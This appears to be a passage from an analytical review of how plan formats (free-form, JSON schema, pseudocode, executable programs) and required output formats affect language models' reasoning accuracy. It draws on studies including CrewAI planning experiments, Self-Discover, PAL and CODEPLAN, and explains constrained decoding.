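The paper's text gives some of these multiples as percentages, such as a 7.4% increase for GPT-OSS-20B on GSM8K, but the table and its caption give them as multiples, so the model took about 7.4 times as long.

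### What a free-form plan changes

On GSM8K, a free-form plan raised Qwen-7B's accuracy from 13.0% to 28.7% and Llama-3.1 8B's from 65.6% to 71.9%. With 1,319 questions, neither gain is likely to be due to chance.

Even with the plan, Llama-3.1 8B scored 71.9% on GSM8K and 37% on MATH, well below the 85.4% and 47.2% that Sprague and colleagues measured with chain-of-thought prompting. Their prompts and MATH problems were different, but the gap suggests that the model did not reason fully without a plan, and that part of its gain with the plan came from writing more before it answered. Orogat and colleagues did not include a chain-of-thought condition, which would have shown how large that part is.

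On GSM8K, free-form plans did the most harm to three models that already solved more than 93% of the questions without a plan. GPT-4.1 fell from 94.2% to 78.2%, Phi-4 from 93.3% to 83.5%, and GPT-OSS-20B from 94.6% to 87.6%. Their high starting scores left little room for improvement, but they don't explain the drops. When other researchers had models without extra training write their own plans and then solve mathematics problems step by step, accuracy usually changed by only a few points, so something else about this set-up probably contributed to the drops.

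On CommonsenseQA, Phi-4 lost 7.1 points and Llama-3.1 8B lost 4.7, while Qwen-7B gained 4.1. The other seven models' scores changed by less than 2 points. On MATH, every model's score except Llama-3.1 8B's changed by 5 points or less. With 100 problems, changes of that size could easily be due to chance.

On average, a free-form plan lowered scores by 2.0 points on GSM8K (excluding DeepSeek-7B) and 1.1 points on CommonsenseQA, and left them unchanged on MATH. These averages are a poor guide to any one model, because large gains and losses cancel out.

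Orogat and colleagues describe accuracy as almost flat under both kinds of plan for GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. Across 18 comparisons between a plan and no plan for these models, accuracy rose in two, by 0.2 points each, stayed the same in four and fell in twelve. Most of the drops are small enough to be chance. The clearest exception is GPT-5.6 Terra on GSM8K, where a free-form plan lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 92.6%, roughly doubling the share of wrong answers.

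### What the schema changes

The format tax is the difference in accuracy between free-form and schema-constrained planning. On MATH, it was large for most of the older models: 28 points for GPT-OSS-20B, 24 for GPT-4.1, 19 for Phi-4 and 13 for Llama-3.1 8B. For the three strongest models, it was between −1 and 1 point.

On GSM8K, the weakest models scored much lower with the schema than with a free-form plan, by as much as 25.3 points for Qwen-7B. But six of the other models scored 0.3 to 6.6 points higher with the schema. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 80.7% with the schema and 78.2% with a free-form plan, both far below its 94.2% without a plan. Something common to both planning conditions therefore lowered its accuracy. On MATH, by contrast, it lost only 2 points with a free-form plan but 26 with the schema.

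The schema clearly improved accuracy in one case. GPT-4o mini scored 90.8% on GSM8K with a schema-constrained plan, 86.5% without a plan and 84.2% with a free-form plan. Orogat and colleagues' statement that schema-constrained planning reduces accuracy "across datasets and models" is therefore too broad.

The researchers changed their advice between versions of the paper. The earlier version, *Understanding Multi-Agent LLM Frameworks*, concluded that free-form plans generally improve or preserve accuracy, and recommended them as the default. In the current version, the researchers call planning optional. They recommend a free-form plan only when a model needs one, and a fixed structure only when other software has to read the plan. The newer advice fits the results better, since free-form plans lowered GSM8K accuracy for six of the nine models with a score in that condition.

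### Do unreadable plans explain the losses?

Orogat and colleagues conclude that, below the strongest models, formatting failures rather than reasoning errors are the main cause of the schema's losses. Their figures allow a simple check. Suppose that every unreadable plan costs the model the question, that failures are equally common on easy and hard questions, and that a readable plan neither helps nor hurts. Then

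predicted accuracy = accuracy without a plan × (1 − failure rate)

For Qwen-7B on GSM8K, the predicted accuracy is 13.0% × (1 − 0.847) = 2.0%, and the actual accuracy was 3.4%. The next table compares the two for seven models.

| Model | GSM8K, predicted / actual | CommonsenseQA, predicted / actual | MATH, predicted / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 2.0 / 3.4 | 41.2 / 37.6 | 2.7 / 4 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 20.1 / 18.0 | 31.9 / 31.2 | 5.4 / 3 |
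| Llama-3.1 8B | 58.7 / 60.3 | 66.7 / 65.4 | 20.3 / 24 |
| Phi-4 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 81.3 / 82.0 | 56.9 / 50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.3 / 91.6 | 80.3 / 81.2 | 40.8 / 48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.5 / 90.8 | 81.8 / 81.3 | 60 / 53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.2 / 80.7 | 87.1 / 87.3 | 86 / 60 |

For the five open models, the prediction is within 2.1 points of the actual score in nine of the ten cases on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, and 3.6 points off in the tenth. On MATH it is off by up to 7.2 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The close match on the first two benchmarks doesn't prove that the failures caused the losses, but any other explanation would have to account for it across very different failure rates.

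A high rate of unreadable plans doesn't always mean a large loss of accuracy. Qwen-7B produced an unreadable plan for 84.7% of GSM8K questions, but it solved only 13.0% of GSM8K questions without a plan, so it would have answered most of them wrongly anyway. If the failures fell evenly on easy and hard questions, they account for at most about 11 points of lost accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, where the model is much more accurate, a failure rate of 41.0% lowered accuracy by about 29 points.

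The assumption of equal difficulty probably doesn't hold for GPT-OSS-20B on MATH. The model produced a readable plan for 51 of the 100 problems and solved 48 in total. If every problem without a readable plan was counted as wrong, the model solved 94% of the problems for which it had one, compared with 80% of all problems when it answered without planning. The model therefore seems to have failed to produce readable plans mostly on harder problems, some of which it would have missed anyway.

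GPT-OSS-20B had formatting failures on only 2.4% of GSM8K questions but on 49% of MATH problems. Harder problems may require longer plans, which offer more chances to break the structure. Mathematical notation could be another cause. Models usually write formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which the command for a square root is "\sqrt". JSON gives the backslash a special meaning, so a single one before "sqrt" makes the whole object invalid. The failure rates alone can't confirm this explanation, because they don't distinguish between kinds of formatting mistakes.

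The close fit also suggests that Qwen-7B got most questions wrong when its plan was unreadable. If the software had continued without a plan in those cases, the model would have stayed near 70% on CommonsenseQA, but it scored 37.6%.

That loss is avoidable. Later CrewAI documentation describes a planning feature that keeps the plan in the agent's internal state instead of adding it to the task description. If the planner has not produced a usable plan after a set number of attempts, the agent continues with its standard procedure. With this design, a formatting failure should mainly waste time, so the weaker models' losses may be much smaller.

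### GPT-4.1 loses accuracy without a single failure

GPT-4.1 followed the schema every time, yet planning in this fixed structure lowered its accuracy by 13.5 points on GSM8K, the largest loss of any model in the study, and by 26 points on MATH, the second largest after GPT-OSS-20B's. Orogat and colleagues describe formatting failure as a weak-model problem that disappears at the frontier, but GPT-4.1 shows that large accuracy losses can remain even without formatting mistakes.

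The MATH result is too large to attribute to chance. McNemar's test normally needs results for each question, but here the totals are enough. GPT-4.1 got 14 problems wrong without a plan, so it can have solved at most 14 problems only with the schema. If it solved exactly 14 that way, it solved 40 only without a plan, and the test statistic is (40 − 14)² / (40 + 14) = 12.5, well above the threshold of 3.84. Any other split that fits the totals gives a higher value.

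One possible explanation is that the plan takes the place of the worked solution. GPT-4.1 probably writes out its calculations when it has no plan, but with a plan already in the context, it may answer too quickly, as if the reasoning were already done. The earlier version of the paper similarly suggested that structured plans sometimes "interfere with downstream reasoning".

*RunAgent* (2026), which presents a system that guides a model through a plan written in ordinary language, offers some outside support for this. In one test, the researchers gave GPT-4o the same plan that their system used and told it to carry out the plan by itself. On both mathematics and scheduling meetings, GPT-4o did slightly worse than when it solved the problems its own way. The researchers suggest that a plan shifts the model's focus from solving the problem to executing the plan. On the scheduling task, their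 system reached much higher accuracy using GPT-4o, so unusable plans are unlikely to explain the drop. But the test doesn't show why GPT-4o did worse, and the drop was far smaller than GPT-4.1's.

Runtime gives another weak hint. On MATH, GPT-4.1 took only 1.2 times as long with the schema as without a plan, while both GPT-5.6 models took 2.5 times as long. Writing and checking a plan takes time, so such a small increase could mean that GPT-4.1's solutions became shorter, but it could also mean that its plans were very short or that the servers were less busy. Counting the tokens in the solutions would be a much better test.

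However, this explanation doesn't fully account for the results on MATH. If a plan replaces the worked solution, a free-form plan should also do serious harm there, because the calculations are longer, but GPT-4.1 lost only 2 points. The model may still write out its work when a problem looks hard, but that would leave the 26-point loss with the schema unexplained.

CrewAI itself could be that cause, because only the schema-constrained plan reaches the model through it. CrewAI surrounds a task with its own instructions, which may affect how the model presents its solution. The 24-point gap between the two kinds of plan on MATH could therefore come from the plan's structure, its position or the surrounding text. Running CrewAI with planning switched off would show how much the framework matters, and placing a schema-constrained plan in the same position as the free-form one would isolate the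 effect of the format.

A third possibility is that a different model wrote the plans. CrewAI uses GPT-4o mini as the planner by default, even if the agents use another model, so GPT-4.1 may have followed plans from a weaker model. The results for the open models are evidence against this. GPT-4o mini never broke the schema when it planned for itself, so the open models should have had almost no formatting failures if it had planned for them too. Instead, their failure rates reached 84.7%. The models on company servers would have had a failure rate of zero with either planner, so their failure rates can't rule out the default. But Orogat and colleagues say that the same model wrote both kinds of plan, and a weaker planner would not explain why GPT-4.1 also did badly on GSM8K with free-form plans.

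None of these explanations has firm evidence behind it, and the losses on GSM8K and MATH may have different causes.

### The cost in time

Schema-constrained plans made every model slower on every benchmark, by a factor of 1.2 to 31.3. Free-form plans usually added much less time, and models took 0.8 to 6.6 times as long with them as without a plan. In two cases, the model finished sooner with a free-form plan. The plan may have made the answer shorter, or the difference may be ordinary variation in speed.

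Formatting failures don't explain the longest delays. GPT-OSS-20B took 18.5 times as long on CommonsenseQA with the schema, although it broke the structure on only 1.3% of the questions. The benchmark may contribute, because a multiple-choice question often needs only a short response, so even a modest plan multiplies the total time. The framework is a less likely cause. Orogat and colleagues timed a trivial question, "What is 2+2?", and found that most frameworks of CrewAI's type added little time to a single call.

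The extra time barely improved accuracy for the strongest models. On GSM8K, Claude Opus 5 took 15 times as long with the schema as without a plan, and scored 0.6 points lower. It also had the highest absolute cost in the study because it wrote longer plans than the other models.

### How much weight the results can bear

CrewAI was the only framework in the study with a planning feature that works while the agents run, so Orogat and colleagues present their result as a finding about CrewAI, not about schema-constrained plans in general. A framework with a simpler schema, or one that retries after a failure, could give quite different results for the weaker models.

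Most of the scores come from a single run. The researchers repeated the MATH runs for Llama-3.1 8B, GPT-OSS-20B and the two GPT-5.6 models, whose accuracy varied by at most 4.1 points and failure rate by at most 3.3. The variation in accuracy is small next to GPT-OSS-20B's 32-point loss with the schema, but larger than most of the differences between the three strongest models on MATH. The researchers did not repeat the runs for GPT-4.1, whose results are the hardest to explain, or for either of the other two benchmarks.

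Repeating a test on the same 100 problems also can't show how the results would differ on another 100. Llama-3.1 8B's rise from 25% to 37% with a free-form plan is well outside the variation between runs. But McNemar's test statistic could be anywhere from 2.3, which is weak evidence of a real gain, to 12, which is good evidence, depending on how much the two sets of solved problems overlap. The gain is plausible, especially since the model also improved on GSM8K, but its size on MATH is very uncertain.

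The researchers also don't make clear exactly which small models they used. For Qwen-7B, they cite a paper on Qwen-VL, a model that also processes images, and for DeepSeek-7B they cite the report on DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model. Several models with 7 billion parameters could go by either name, and their mathematical ability differs greatly. Anyone trying to reproduce the rise from 13.0% to 28.7% with another version of Qwen might find a much smaller effect.

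The biggest limit on these conclusions is that it is unclear whether the models reasoned in writing when they had no plan. GPT-4.1 very probably did, so its losses reflect the effect of adding a plan to that reasoning or replacing it with one. Qwen-7B may have answered directly, in which case its gain of 15.7 points combines the effect of the plan with that of reasoning in writing, and ordinary chain-of-thought might have achieved as much or more.

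## Do prose, outline, code and JSON plans work equally well?

The formats don't work equally well. In the closest test of plan structure, models scored 9 to 12 points higher on MATH with prose plans than with JSON plans. But pseudocode worked better than ordinary language when researchers trained models to write plans, and a plan written as a program can beat step-by-step reasoning if an interpreter runs it.

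### Prose against JSON

The JSON plans in that test come from an older method. Zhou, Pujara and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Discover*, gave language models a list of 39 "reasoning modules", which are general pieces of advice such as "Let's think step by step". The model turned them into a plan in three steps:

1. Select the modules that suit the task.
2. Adapt them to the task. For arithmetic, "break the problem into subproblems" might become "calculate each arithmetic operation in order".
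3. Implement them as a list of named fields, in a format similar to JSON.

The model solves a question by filling in the plan's empty fields. In one puzzle, it had to name the shape drawn by a series of commands. The plan had a field for the start and end points of each line, and another for whether the path was closed. After filling in these fields, the model correctly answered "heptagon", while chain-of-thought and Plan-and-Solve both led to "kite".

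On most tasks the model wrote one plan and reused it for every question, but on MATH it wrote a new plan for each problem. The table includes T4D, a test where the model must work out what the characters in a story know and decide how to act.

| Method | PaLM 2-L: BIG-Bench Hard / T4D / MATH | GPT-4: BIG-Bench Hard / T4D / MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 56 / 30 / 45 | 58 / 51 / 70.5 |
| Chain-of-thought | 60 / 40 / 42 | 75 / 52 / 71 |
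| Plan-and-Solve | 61 / 42 / 49 | 73 / 53 / 70 |
| Self-Discover | 67 / 69 / 50.5 | 81 / 85 / 73 |

The gains on T4D are very large. On MATH, Self-Discover beat Plan-and-Solve by only 1.5 and 3 points, which could be chance on 200 problems. Calculation was a bigger obstacle there than planning. Zhou and colleagues traced 74.7% of PaLM 2-L's failures on MATH to mistakes in calculation and judged 87.5% of its plans correct, meaning that an expert could solve the problem by following them.

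Self-Discover uses JSON plans because they are easy to interpret and because earlier work had reported that JSON improved reasoning. Its results can't confirm that JSON improves reasoning, since its plans differ from Plan-and-Solve's in content as well as format.

Gunasekara and Ratnayake (2025), in *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover*, compared JSON plans with prose plans. In their version of Self-Discover, called iSelf-Discover, the model selects and adapts modules for each question separately, writes a plan in one of the two formats, and follows it. They tested two large open models, Llama-3.1 405B and Mistral Large, on 200 MATH problems that matched the full test set in topic and difficulty.

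| Plan | Llama: BIG-Bench Hard / T4D / MATH | Mistral: BIG-Bench Hard / T4D / MATH |
|---|---|---|
| JSON, one for the whole task | 86.6 / 100.0 / – | 82.0 / 96.6 / – |
| JSON, one for each question | 85.1 / 73.2 / 63.5 | 83.1 / 76.1 / 67.5 |
| Prose, one for each question | 87.3 / 78.9 / 75.5 | 85.6 / 82.1 / 76.5 |

The headline improvement of up to 18.90% on MATH is relative, and corresponds to Llama's 12-point gain over a score of 63.5%. Mistral gained 9 points, a relative improvement of 13.33%. With plans for individual questions, prose also did better on the other two benchmarks, by about 2 points on BIG-Bench Hard and 6 on T4D.

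Llama's gain on MATH is hard to attribute to chance. Even if the two sets of solved problems overlapped as little as possible, McNemar's test statistic would be 4.7, above the threshold of 3.84. For Mistral, the statistic could be from 2.9 to 18, depending on the overlap.

However, the two conditions also differ in how the model reasons after planning. A model with a JSON plan solves the problem in JSON, by filling in the plan's fields, while a model with a prose plan reasons in prose. The gap of 9 to 12 points therefore measures the accuracy lost by both planning and reasoning in JSON. The researchers report only accuracy, so the gap may also include formatting failures.

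On T4D, the content of the plan mattered more than its format. A single JSON plan for the whole benchmark, which the model wrote after seeing ten example questions without answers, did far better than prose plans for individual questions. The questions have a similar structure, so one good plan fits them all. When the model saw five example questions before writing each prose plan, accuracy rose to 86.4% for Llama and 88.3% for Mistral, still well below the scores with the single JSON plan.

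The effect of plan format on BIG-Bench Hard also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. For counting objects, Mistral scored 84.8% with JSON plans for individual questions and 97.6% with prose. For putting words in alphabetical order, it scored 78.0% with JSON and 67.6% with prose. A list of words fits naturally into JSON, which may explain the reversal, but Llama's scores on that task were almost the same in both formats.

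### Four kinds of plan in ordinary language

Plans without a required structure can still differ in content. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (St Sauver, 2026) compared four kinds of plan with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. LLaDA starts with a response that is all blanks and fills it in over many steps, working on all positions in parallel. The start of a solution may therefore still be blank while the model is working on the end. St Sauver expected a plan to help because all of it is available to the model from the first step.

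Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model than LLaDA, wrote a plan of up to 100 tokens for each problem without seeing the correct answer. A "strategy" gives the general approach in a sentence or two, and an "outline" lists the steps without results. "Constraints" list key facts and likely mistakes, and a "hybrid" combines a strategy with the main constraints. The table gives LLaDA's accuracy in percent when it could write 256 tokens.

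| Benchmark | No plan | Strategy | Outline | Constraints | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.6 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 86.0 | 87.2 |
| MATH-500 | 35.8 | 37.4 | 36.6 | 37.6 | 41.8 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 37.2 | 50.0 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 48.2 |
| Countdown (reach a target with three numbers) | 19.1 | 28.5 | 21.5 | 14.5 | 31.2 |
| Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid | 6.9 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 6.2 |

On GSM8K, all four kinds of plan raised accuracy by similar amounts, from 9.3 to 11.6 points. The choice of plan mattered more on MATH-500, where the hybrid plan raised accuracy by 6.0 points and the others each raised it by less than 2. On programming and Countdown, plans containing only constraints lowered accuracy. St Sauver argues that this is because a list of facts and pitfalls doesn't include a method for constructing a solution.

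St Sauver also reports that plans lowered LLaDA's Sudoku accuracy by up to 5.9 points, from 11.6% to 5.7%, but only when the model was limited to 128 tokens. With 256 tokens, accuracy without a plan was only 6.9%, and plans changed it by between −0.8 and +1.0 points. These results are better evidence that plans don't help with Sudoku than that they do harm. A short text probably can't describe which digits are still possible in every row, column and box, which would explain why plans didn't help.

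Which model wrote the plan mattered much more than the plan's format. On GSM8K, hybrid plans from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, lowered LLaDA's accuracy by 6.8 points, while plans from Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model than Sonnet, raised it by 6.7 points. LLaDA's accuracy differed by 18.4 points between the best and worst planners. When LLaDA wrote its own plans, its accuracy was 74.9%, no different from its accuracy without a plan.

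For 212 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, Sonnet's plan contained the correct answer, a number that did not appear in the question. St Sauver estimates that these leaked answers account for at most 1.4 points of the 11.6-point gain.

To find out which parts of a plan matter, St Sauver altered the plans for GSM8K.

| What LLaDA received | Accuracy | Change from no plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plan with a plausible but wrong strategy | 59.3% | −16.3 |
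| Plan for a different problem | 71.0% | −4.6 |
| Correct strategy with altered numbers | 74.5% | −1.1 |
| No plan | 75.6% | – |
| Random tokens | 78.2% | +2.6 |
| The plan's words in random order | 80.0% | +4.4 |
| The real plan | 86.9% | +11.3 |

Altering the numbers in a plan lowered accuracy by 12.4 points compared with the real plan. This removed the plan's entire benefit and left accuracy 1.1 points below the score without a plan. St Sauver concludes from the 1.1-point difference that the model follows a plan's strategy but is robust to changes in its numbers. The comparison with the real plan is more relevant, and it shows that wrong numbers evidently mislead the model. A plan can still work without numbers, since strategy plans contain none and raised accuracy by 10.1 points.

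A plan's words in random order produced nearly 40% of the real plan's gain. Part of the benefit therefore comes from extra text and relevant vocabulary, and doesn't depend on the plan making sense.

### Do the results carry over to ordinary models?

St Sauver gave Llama-3.1 8B, which writes from left to right, the same Sonnet plans that LLaDA received. Llama's accuracy rose from 82.0% to 87.7% on GSM8K, half of LLaDA's gain, and from 43.0% to 49.6% on MATH-500, about the same as LLaDA's gain.

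LLaDA's lower starting score may explain some of the difference on GSM8K. A compressed version of Llama that scored 73.2% without a plan gained 7.1 points with one. Faulty repetitions in about 5% of its responses with plans probably reduced that gain. On MATH-500, weaker plans written by Haiku raised Llama's accuracy by 5.2 points but lowered LLaDA's by 1.4.

So a stronger model's plan can help a left-to-right model too, as GPT-4's plans did in the experiment by Qiu and colleagues. But St Sauver tested the four kinds of plan and the altered plans only on LLaDA, and their ranking could differ for Llama.

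*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) compared formats in left-to-right models, though on a very different kind of task. The models had to complete 158 difficult tasks on simulated websites, using plans written as a list of sub-goals, a checklist, pseudocode or a narrative. The best format depended on the models involved. When Gemini 2.5 Flash followed its own plans, it completed 13 tasks at least once in five attempts with pseudocode and 9 with sub-goals. When it followed plans by GPT-4.1 mini, it completed 11 with pseudocode and 17 with sub-goals. These counts are too small to rank the formats for any model, but they don't suggest that one format is best for all models.

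### Programs that an interpreter runs

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) showed OpenAI's Codex a few word problems with Python solutions and had it write a program for each new problem. An interpreter then ran the program, as in Sprague and colleagues' later tests with an external solver. Gao and colleagues also tested Codex without the interpreter, so it had to state the program's result itself.

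| What Codex writes | What does the calculation | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The model, at once | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Chain-of-thought | The model, step by step | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| Program and its result | The model, at once | 23.2% | – |
| Program only | Python interpreter | 72.0% | 61.2% |

The last two rows separate the effect of the notation from that of the interpreter. The notation alone gained only 3.5 points over a direct answer, and the interpreter added another 48.8. Without an interpreter, the model had to do all the calculations at once, as in Sprague and colleagues' test of a plan followed by a direct answer. It might have done much better if it had also written down the value of each variable, so the low score doesn't show that Python is a bad notation for reasoning.

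Gao and colleagues, who created GSM8K-Hard, compared Codex's step-by-step reasoning on 25 problems before and after replacing the numbers with larger ones. The reasoning was almost identical for 16 of the problems, which suggests that arithmetic was the main cause of the errors.

Writing programs for an interpreter to run may help with more than arithmetic. It raised Codex's accuracy on GSM8K by 6.4 points, while Wei and colleagues' calculator raised it by only 2.3. Writing a program may also help the model set up the problem correctly, or the interpreter may prevent mistakes that a calculator doesn't, such as copying a result wrongly.

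*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses much the same method and reports an average gain of around 12% over chain-of-thought on eight sets of mathematical and financial questions. The method requires a model that writes code well. On GSM8K, an early version of GPT-3 with weak coding ability did better with chain-of-thought, while two later versions did better with programs.

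*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an interpreter can't check whether the program represents the problem correctly. If the program for Grace and Alex added 2 pounds where it should subtract them, Python would return 627 instead of 623 without any warning.

### Code plans that the model follows itself

*CODEPLAN* (Wen, Guan and colleagues, 2025) uses code without an interpreter. Its models write a plan in pseudocode, which looks like Python but doesn't have to run, and then solve the problem in ordinary language. One of the questions is how many digits it takes to number the pages of a 240-page book. Before training, Mistral-7B, an open model, answered 3. After training, it wrote a plan to count the digits separately for pages with one, two and three digits, then add them up. It then worked through the calculation in words and got 9 × 1 + 90 × 2 + 141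 × 3 = 612.

For training, the researchers took 2 million questions and responses from a web dataset and had Llama 3 8B summarise the logic of each response as pseudocode. They also trained control models on the same questions and responses without the plans.

| Model | GSM8K: untrained / trained without plans / CodePlan | MATH: untrained / trained without plans / CodePlan |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 / 54.1 / 59.5 | 18.8 / 31.5 / 34.3 |
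| Llama 2 7B | 16.5 / 30.7 / 33.8 | 7.8 / 19.6 / 20.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 30.2 / 44.3 / 49.5 | 9.9 / 23.6 / 27.4 |

The plans added 3.1 to 5.4 points on GSM8K and 1.2 to 3.8 on MATH. The researchers' headline figure is much larger, a relative gain of 25.1% averaged over 13 benchmarks. Averaging relative gains heavily weights benchmarks with low starting scores. For Mistral-7B, a rise from 6.0% to 10.7% on an instruction-following test counts as a 78.3% gain, while a rise from 31.5% to 34.3% on MATH counts as 8.9%.

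All three untrained models scored lower on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH with a Plan-and-Solve prompt to plan in words than without it.

Wen and colleagues then replaced the pseudocode in the training data with plans in ordinary language. Training on these plans worked better than training without plans, but not as well as training on pseudocode. The relative advantage of pseudocode was 4% on mathematics (about 2 points for a model that scores around 50%), 27.2% on symbolic puzzles and 27.5% on a test in which the model acts in a simulated household. *PGPO* (2025), which trains agents, also reports an advantage for pseudocode plans.

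To explain the difference, Wen and colleagues measured how well the trained models predicted the plans and responses in a sample of the training data. For a question X, a plan Z and a response Y, they added two losses:

−log p(Z | X) − log p(Y | X, Z)

The first is low when the model gives the plan a high probability, and the second is low when it gives the response a high probability given the plan.

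| Type of plan | Loss for the plan | Loss for the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.689 | 0.689 |
| Ordinary language | 0.351 | 0.337 | 0.688 |
| Pseudocode | 0.237 | 0.347 | 0.580 |

Both kinds of plan made the response about equally easy to predict. The pseudocode plans themselves had a lower loss, which the researchers attribute to pseudocode's precision and to the large amount of code in models' original training data. But code also contains many routine words and symbols that are easy to predict, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean a better plan.

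The researchers also trained a model to write programs for an interpreter to run. It did best on SVAMP's simple word problems, but on MATH it scored lower than the model trained without plans. An interpreter helps only if the model can express the whole problem as a working program. Competition problems often need algebraic insight that is hard to put into code. With a pseudocode plan, the model can leave that part to the written solution.

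### Structure for the model and structure for software

The formats in these experiments contain two kinds of structure. In the plan for numbering pages, the separate cases for one, two and three digits are part of the solution, and leaving one out would change the answer. The quotation marks and commas in a JSON plan only help software find the fields, and a person would understand the plan the same way without them.

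The field names in a Self-Discover plan help the model solve the problem, as in the puzzle about drawing commands, but the punctuation around them does not. Comments and meaningful variable names don't change what a Python program outputs, but they can also help the model. When Gao and colleagues removed the comments from their example programs and replaced the variable names with random characters, accuracy on two reasoning tasks fell below that of chain-of-thought.

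This distinction helps explain why pseudocode can beat prose while JSON does worse. Wen and colleagues' plans use code to express cases and repeated steps, and they can't cause a formatting failure because no software has to read them. CrewAI's schema, by contrast, exists largely so that software can read the plan. Putting a plan in JSON gives the model no new information about how to solve the problem unless the fields are well chosen.

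None of these experiments tests the distinction directly. Gunasekara and Ratnayake came closest, but their models wrote a new plan in each format, so the plans could differ in quality as well as format. A cleaner test would present the same finished plan once as JSON and once as plain sentences, with the same wording, and have the model write its solution in prose both times.

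## Does a required output format make reasoning worse, and where does the loss arise?

A required format often lowers open models' accuracy on mathematics by several percentage points, while the newest closed models usually lose little or nothing. In the largest study, most of the loss came from the instruction to use the format, and constrained decoding added less. Individual models can lose far more than the average, and some reported losses arise because a program failed to read correct answers.

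Most of these experiments put the whole response into the format, with the reasoning in one field and the answer in another. When only the plan has to follow a schema, the model can still solve the problem in free text afterwards. The experiments therefore show how a format can interfere with reasoning, but they don't measure how much accuracy a model would lose by writing only its plan in that format.

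### Three sources of loss

When a developer asks a model for JSON, the instruction in the prompt can change how the model reasons, for example by making it write less. Constrained decoding can block a token that the model needed. The software that reads the output can reject a correct answer or extract the wrong number, as it did with the unreadable plans in CrewAI. Researchers can separate these effects with three comparisons on the same questions.

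| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Free text, minus JSON that the prompt requests but nothing enforces | The instruction |
| Requested JSON, minus JSON that the prompt requests and the software enforces | Constrained decoding |
| The same outputs with a lenient reader, minus a strict reader | The reading software |

A strict parser accepts an answer only in the exact form the developer specified, while a lenient one looks for the answer anywhere in the response, sometimes using another language model.

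### How constrained decoding works

Before the model writes each token, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which programmers call masking, and scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1. For a token t that the format allows,

p_c(t | text so far) = p(t | text so far) / Z

where Z is the total probability the model gave to all the allowed tokens.

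Take the problem about Grace and Alex again, where the correct answer is 623. The schema allows only a whole number in the field "answer", and the model has just written `{"answer": ` without any reasoning before it. With invented probabilities, and treating each number as one token, the next step could look like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
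| 498 | 0.54 | Yes | 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.60 |
| 623 | 0.36 | Yes | 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.40 |
| Together | 0.10 | No | 0 |

If the model writes 623, it then closes the object. If it writes 498, Alex's weight, then without the mask it would close the object 10% of the time and continue with "+ 125 = 623" the other 90%. The mask blocks the plus sign, so the model's answer remains 498.

With masking, the model is right 40% of the time. Without masking, accuracy would be 36% if the parser accepted only the valid object containing 623. If the parser also accepted "498 + 125 = 623" and "Together they weigh 623", accuracy would be 36% + 48.6% + 10% = 94.6%. Masking therefore raises accuracy by 4 points compared with strict parsing of the unmasked outputs, but lowers it by about 55 points compared with lenient parsing.

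The mask does harm here because it checks only whether the next token can be part of a valid output. It lets the model start with 498, although without the mask the model would rarely stop there. If the software instead generated many complete outputs without the mask and kept only the valid ones, 623 would make up 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.054), or 87%, of them. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes several methods that approximate this result by repeated sampling. These methods can reduce only the part of the loss that masking causes.

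### The dispute of 2024

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked five models to put their reasoning and answers into one of three data formats, JSON, XML or YAML. They averaged each score over nine versions of the prompt and used a language model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract the answers. They also tested JSON mode, a setting some providers offer to make a model produce valid JSON. The table gives their GSM8K scores in percent.

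| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON mode | Requested JSON with a parsing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 23.4 | – | 60.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5 | 84.2 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 | 22.8 |

Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions make reasoning worse, and that stricter ones generally do more harm. The second conclusion has clear exceptions. Llama 3 8B did much better in JSON mode than when it was only asked for JSON in the prompt. GPT-4o mini scored 94.6% in free text, 87.2% with a requested format and 87.0% in JSON mode, but 91.7% with a newer setting that guarantees a fixed schema.

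The causes of the loss also differ between models. Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors are not the main cause. This is clearly true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which lost 27 points when asked for JSON although almost all of its outputs were readable. But parsing errors could explain most of Claude 3 Haiku's loss. If they were equally common on easy and hard questions and each one made the answer count as wrong, they would lower its accuracy from 86.5% to 34.5%, which is 52 of the 63 points it lost. Its score also varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of 23 points, so the average is a poor guide to its score on any one prompt.

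Much of the accuracy lost in JSON mode probably comes from losing chain-of-thought rather than from the format itself. When Tam and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on joining the last letters of four names, every JSON-mode response gave the answer before the reasoning, so the model was in effect answering directly. Its accuracy was 1.8%, compared with 56.7% in free text. The researchers attribute the large drops in JSON mode on reasoning tasks in general to the same reversed order. A developer could avoid this part of the loss by making the model fill in the reasoning field first.

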